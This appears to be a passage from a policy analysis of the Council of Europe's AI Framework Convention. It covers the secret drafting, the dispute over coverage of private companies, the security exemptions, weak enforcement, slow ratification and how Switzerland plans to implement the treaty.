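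Confidential talks are normal at the Council of Europe. In the 1960s its ministers rejected a proposal to publish the working papers behind its treaties. Governments probably compromise more easily in private. Still, the rights to human review and to see records disappeared from the text during closed drafting. Campaigners therefore had some reason to think their absence from the talks had made a difference, though the timing does not show who asked for the change.

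### The charge that Schneider favoured the United States

The same secrecy makes it hard to judge the anonymous complaint that Schneider and the secretariat had pushed American arguments. He clearly wanted a global treaty rather than a European one. He said at EuroDIG that there had been "hard fights" over the question, that the media had reported criticism of him as too inviting to non-European countries, and that he and the secretariat were convinced a global reach was important. Mario Hernández Ramos, the Spanish delegate, praised him for having been keen on a global reach from the beginning.

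But Schneider could want the Americans to join without taking their side on each article, even if that gave their objections more weight. The early drafts count somewhat in his favour. He and the secretariat prepared them, and they contained both the individual rights and direct coverage of private companies, which the United States opposed. He may have been working from CAHAI's proposals rather than his own preferences, but a chair set on pleasing Washington would be unlikely to have started with those provisions.

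The news site Euractiv suggested another motive, that a diplomatic success could help former Swiss minister Alain Berset in his campaign for Secretary General of the Council of Europe, which he later won. Schneider dismissed the idea, saying he had spoken to Berset two or three times in 13 years and that Berset probably wouldn't recognise him. Swissinfo offered no evidence of any arrangement between them.

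The best evidence on the charge of bias would be each government's positions and how Schneider dealt with them. Stoyanova asked the CAI's secretariat for the preparatory papers, and it replied in April 2025 that they were not public.

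## Whether the treaty binds states more than voluntary principles do

At the EuroDIG panel in June 2024, Wolfgang Benedek, an international lawyer at the University of Graz, agreed that a binding treaty had an advantage over UNESCO's voluntary text. But he told the negotiators that governments seemed free to carry out the Convention however they liked, including by letting companies regulate themselves. If so, he asked, "what is the value added of a binding convention?"

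The explanatory report largely supports his reading. According to the report, governments must do more than acknowledge the risks of companies' AI systems, but they can use "voluntary measures". A state could therefore ratify the treaty and encourage codes of conduct it might have encouraged anyway.

David Fairchild, the Canadian delegate, replied that "a half loaf is better than no loaf". He said that getting a treaty is sometimes more important than getting the language right, and that this one had to be equally pleasant or equally unpleasant to everyone who might sign. Mario Hernández Ramos, the Spanish delegate, agreed. He saw no difficulty for EU members, because the AI Act already covered their companies. According to EuroDIG's transcript, he said that for countries such as Canada, the United States and Israel, a general agreement, and trust that they want to regulate, was better than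 nothing.

But nearly all these governments had already endorsed the OECD's principles, UNESCO's or both, and Benedek wanted to know what the treaty added to them. Voluntary principles also rely on trust. Fairchild had given a better answer earlier in the session, when he said that states take on legal obligations by joining a treaty and that nothing else under discussion internationally would bind them. How much this matters depends on what the obligations cover and what happens to a government that ignores them.

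Schneider, who was moderating, did not answer Benedek directly, but he questioned whether the EU had "no problem", since its members were struggling to apply the AI Act alongside several other new digital laws. He also said that making the Convention and the Act work would be at least as complex as writing them.

### The dispute over private companies

Self-regulation worried Benedek because companies build most AI systems. How far the treaty should cover them was the main dispute of the negotiations.

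On 24 January 2024, seven weeks before the CAI agreed the text, American industry groups wrote to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State. They advised him "strongly" against binding standards for private industry, which they said would endanger American leadership in AI. They also complained that EU laws such as the Digital Markets Act already discriminated against American companies. According to Swissinfo, American delegates proposed leaving binding rules for companies out of the treaty, apparently in response to this pressure.

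Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took the same side on legal grounds, arguing that treaties of this kind traditionally protect people from the state, not from other private parties. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy thought this view was out of date, because with AI the greatest threat comes from companies. He warned that companies spreading deepfakes and disinformation would face no consequences.

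More than 90 NGOs and academics signed an open letter asking the negotiators to cover both the public and private sectors. One of them, the Zurich political scientist Karsten Donnay, told Swissinfo that the treaty should include "everyone or no one". Another, Tarek Naguib of the Swiss group Humanrights.ch, was glad the treaty would not be purely European but feared that exempting companies would suggest human rights were open to compromise.

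The argument from tradition is weaker than it sounds. Human rights treaties bind states rather than companies, but they can require a state to protect people from each other, and the Strasbourg court has long interpreted the European Convention on Human Rights this way. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention also covers both the public and private sectors. There was plenty of precedent for requiring governments to regulate companies, so the disagreement was probably about whether governments wanted to regulate them.

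By early 2024 the drafting group was considering two options. Under the "opt-out" version, which the EU and civil society supported, the treaty would apply to the public and private sectors, but a state could temporarily exempt its companies, and the states would review the arrangement after a few years. Under the "opt-in" version, which American industry strongly preferred and the Swiss delegation also supported, the treaty would bind only the public sector, and governments would only "seek to ensure" suitable measures for companies. An unnamed insider told Swissinfo that the United States disliked the opt-out because openly exempting its companies would look bad.

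The final text of Article 3(1)(b) is a compromise. The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each Party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. Each Party must declare by the time it ratifies how it will do this, either by applying the treaty's main principles and obligations to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures".

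The final text is stronger than the opt-in draft, because "shall address" imposes a duty and "seek to ensure" hardly does. It is weaker than the opt-out draft, which started from full coverage and allowed only temporary exemptions. A Party can rely on other measures indefinitely and change its declaration at any time. The explanatory report says only that the drafters expect such Parties' approaches to develop over time. The campaigners did gain some openness, since every Party has to state its choice publicly, but a Party can call that choice "other appropriate measures", which sounds much better than "exemption".

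### What Norway, Ukraine and the EU declared

By 23 October 2026 only three signatories had made such a declaration, and the Dutch government's treaty database reproduces all three. When Norway signed, it declared that it would apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to private companies. Those chapters contain nearly all the treaty's substance, including the articles on remedies and risk. Norway gave no further details and attached no conditions. The promise may require fairly little extra of Norway, because it adopts most of the EU's single-market law anyway.

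Ukraine chose the other option when it signed in May 2025. It said it would take "other appropriate measures" consistent with the treaty's purpose but did not name any.

The EU made its declaration when it ratified in May 2026. Like Norway, it promised to apply Chapters II to VI to companies, but it will do so through the AI Act and possibly other EU laws. Hernández Ramos had predicted this at EuroDIG. The declaration covers companies that sell, make available or use AI systems in the EU, so it includes many American companies.

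Suppose a private employer uses an AI system to reject job applicants. In Norway, once the treaty is in force, the state will have to make sure that a rejected applicant whose rights are significantly affected can get enough information to contest the decision. In the EU, she would rely on the AI Act, which treats recruitment systems as high-risk. In Ukraine, her position would depend on measures the government has yet to describe, which could include a voluntary code for employers. Benedek's objection therefore applies most strongly to states that follow Ukraine's approach.

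The treaty could still make some difference in the EU, even though the Act is more detailed. If the EU repealed or badly weakened the Act, it would have to replace the lost protection or break its promise to the other Parties. A voluntary principle would restrain the EU less. The treaty's terms are so general, though, that it is hard to say how much the treaty would restrain it.

The other 18 signatories have made no declaration and need not make one until they ratify. They include Switzerland, as well as the United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, whose governments argued against binding rules for companies. A declaration by the United States would matter most because most of the world's largest AI companies are American, but it may never have to make one.

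### Security, defence and research

Under Article 3, a Party also need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, though these must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence, as well as research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing those systems could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

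The defence exclusion was nearly unavoidable because the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside the organisation's work, but the security exemption was a political choice. During the talks, Swissinfo reported that the draft allowed a security exemption and listed it among the signs that human rights had lost their central place.

The explanatory report limits the exemption somewhat by keeping ordinary police work covered as long as national security is not at stake. The Convention therefore applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar. But if an intelligence service uses the same software to identify people at a protest, the government can say that it is protecting national security, and the Convention gives no outside body the power to overrule it. The exemption could harm protesters in Canada or Japan more than those in Europe, who could still turn to the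 European Court of Human Rights.

Fairchild said the delegates spent a lot of time working out how to exempt research and development from regulation while still respecting people's rights. There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a system that nobody uses seldom harms anyone, and the treaty still covers real-world tests that could affect people's rights. But the exemption also means the treaty largely takes effect after a company has made its main design decisions.

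On these subjects, governments accepted more in the voluntary texts than in the binding one. UNESCO's Recommendation has no general exemption for national security. It states that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, and that people should not, as a rule, leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Governments could endorse these statements at little risk because nobody can hold them to the text, but they kept more discretion in the treaty, which they knew would bind them. The voluntary principles therefore include limits that the treaty does not, which is a good reason to keep both.

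### Who checks that states comply

Every Party must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about public authorities and companies, first within two years of joining and regularly after that. The Conference decides the reports' format. It can also hold public hearings and help settle disputes.

The reporting duty adds less than it seems to, because UNESCO's constitution already obliges its members to report on what they do about its recommendations. The checks are also milder than those in the Council of Europe's own treaty on national minorities, under which a committee of independent experts examines each country's report, visits the country and publishes its opinion. The AI Convention sets up no such committee, so governments will mainly assess one another, and they may be reluctant to criticise a partner that could criticise them in return.

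A government that breaks the treaty faces no fine and no international court. If two Parties disagree about what the treaty requires, they have to negotiate or find another peaceful solution. Individuals cannot complain to any international body under the treaty, and a Party can leave with a few months' notice.

A lecturer from the University of South Africa raised the question of enforcement at EuroDIG. She or he said the EU's data protection law had gained more influence in Africa than the international convention on the subject, because African businesses have to deal with it when they sign contracts with EU partners. The AI Convention has no comparable commercial pressure behind it, though the AI Act may well have.

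Fairchild also said the delegates understood human rights well but were much less sure what a legal duty to uphold democracy or the rule of law involved, because there were few cases to draw on. Other governments will find it hard to show that a state has broken a duty whose meaning they never settled.

The treaty does more at the national level. Each Party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, such as a data protection authority, and ensure that it is independent and has the powers, expertise and money it needs. Such bodies are optional in UNESCO's text. A government that underfunded its oversight body would be breaking the treaty, and opposition parties, journalists and sometimes judges could cite the breach against it. The Convention also forbids reservations, apart from one for federal states, so a government cannot ratify it and exclude the articles it dislikes.

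These are real differences from the voluntary principles, but they have the most effect in countries with independent courts and a free press. The Convention would put little pressure on a government that controls both.

HUDERIA, the CAI's method for assessing risk, could make supervision easier. Fairchild said that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, was leading work on a general framework that countries could use. Canada had contributed a case study from its immigration department, which uses many AI systems. No Party has to use HUDERIA, but if many did, their reports would be easier to compare. A voluntary method would then make a binding duty more effective, which is the kind of combination Schneider has in mind.

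### Signatures and ratifications

None of these duties applies yet. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch database listed 21 signatories (20 states and the EU) but only one ratification. The EU completed that ratification at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the organisation. At least four more ratifications were therefore necessary. A waiting period of three to four months follows, so even if four states had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. Several websites wrongly say that it is already in force.

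None of the EU's members has signed separately, so the three required member states will probably have to come from the other 19 members of the Council of Europe. Fifteen of these have signed, including San Marino, the United Kingdom and Ukraine. The most recent are North Macedonia and Albania, which signed in May and June 2026. The five signatories from outside the organisation are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

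Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not do anything that would defeat its purpose. This duty is weak and does not require a government to inform or protect anyone. So more than two years after the first signatures, the Convention binds states hardly more than the voluntary principles do. UNESCO's members, by contrast, could start using its Recommendation on the day they adopted it.

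The delay is not unusual for a treaty, and most of these governments must first change their laws or consult their parliaments. Three more European ratifications over the next few years would not be surprising. But CAHAI warned in 2020 that states might sign and never ratify, and the record so far gives little reason to dismiss that worry.

### How Switzerland plans to carry out the treaty

Switzerland signed the treaty in March 2025 and plans to combine binding law with self-regulation, which makes it a useful test of Benedek's question. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council, the country's government, took note of an interim report on these plans. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), the general law is to cover only areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination. The government wants to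 make other legal changes sector by sector where possible. Guidelines, industry standards and companies' own commitments will remain voluntary, and Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes them as a supplement to the binding measures.

Along with the announcement, the Federal Office of Communications (BAKOM) published a survey of what federal offices are doing or planning in each sector and a "toolbox" for companies and trade associations that want to write an AI code. BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* had earlier said that the non-binding measures should also take account of how well the Swiss approach fits with those of Switzerland's main trading partners.

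An advisory meeting chaired by Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, discussed self-regulation in the media and energy industries, which the Swiss government said would help implement the Convention. Swiss publishers, broadcasters and the national news agency have since adopted a code of conduct on AI based on the Convention, according to Digital Watch's *Swiss media groups launch responsible AI journalism framework*. This is what Benedek had in mind. A voluntary code can be a sensible choice for the media, because most democracies are wary of state control there, but a newspaper can ignore the code without breaking the law.

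Switzerland also provides some of the best evidence that a treaty can add something to voluntary principles. A legal analysis published by BAKOM found that existing Swiss law already applied fully to AI, but that parts of it would have to change if the country ratified the treaty. Switzerland had endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019 and UNESCO's in 2021, and neither obliged it to change any law. The treaty did not cause the whole reform, since according to the same analysis AI made some changes necessary anyway. But ratification gives the government a list of what the law must contain and a reason to change it without delay.

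Switzerland has not moved very quickly to ratify the treaty. The Swiss Federal Chancellery had said the bill would be ready for public consultation by the end of 2026, but the government now plans to start the consultation in spring 2027. Parliament must then debate the bill, and opponents could demand a referendum, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify before 2028.

### The motion for a treaty on severe risks

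In autumn 2026 Linda de Ventura, a Social Democratic member of the Swiss parliament, and 14 colleagues called for a different binding treaty, one that would address severe risks from especially powerful AI and be as ambitious as possible. They wanted the government to use the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 to start an international process towards it. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council rejected the motion but shared some of the concern behind it.

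In July, Rösti said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). By October, members of parliament from every group were pressing the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the summit, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

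The government does recommend that parliament accept a separate motion from all the parliamentary groups calling for more ambition and money for the summit, wrote Andrey (2026) in *Parldigi direkt*, a column by Swiss politicians. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who backs that motion, wants the summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks. He thinks the government has become more open to an ambitious summit after some initial hesitation. Supporting this motion is compatible with rejecting the earlier request, since a host can want a successful summit without committing itself in advance to treaty talks that other countries might refuse to join.

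Rejecting de Ventura's motion is also compatible with ratifying the Convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than control of the most powerful systems. But the rejection shows that the Swiss government's support for binding AI rules has limits. The government's positions are not evidence of what Schneider would have chosen, although his office is part of Rösti's department.
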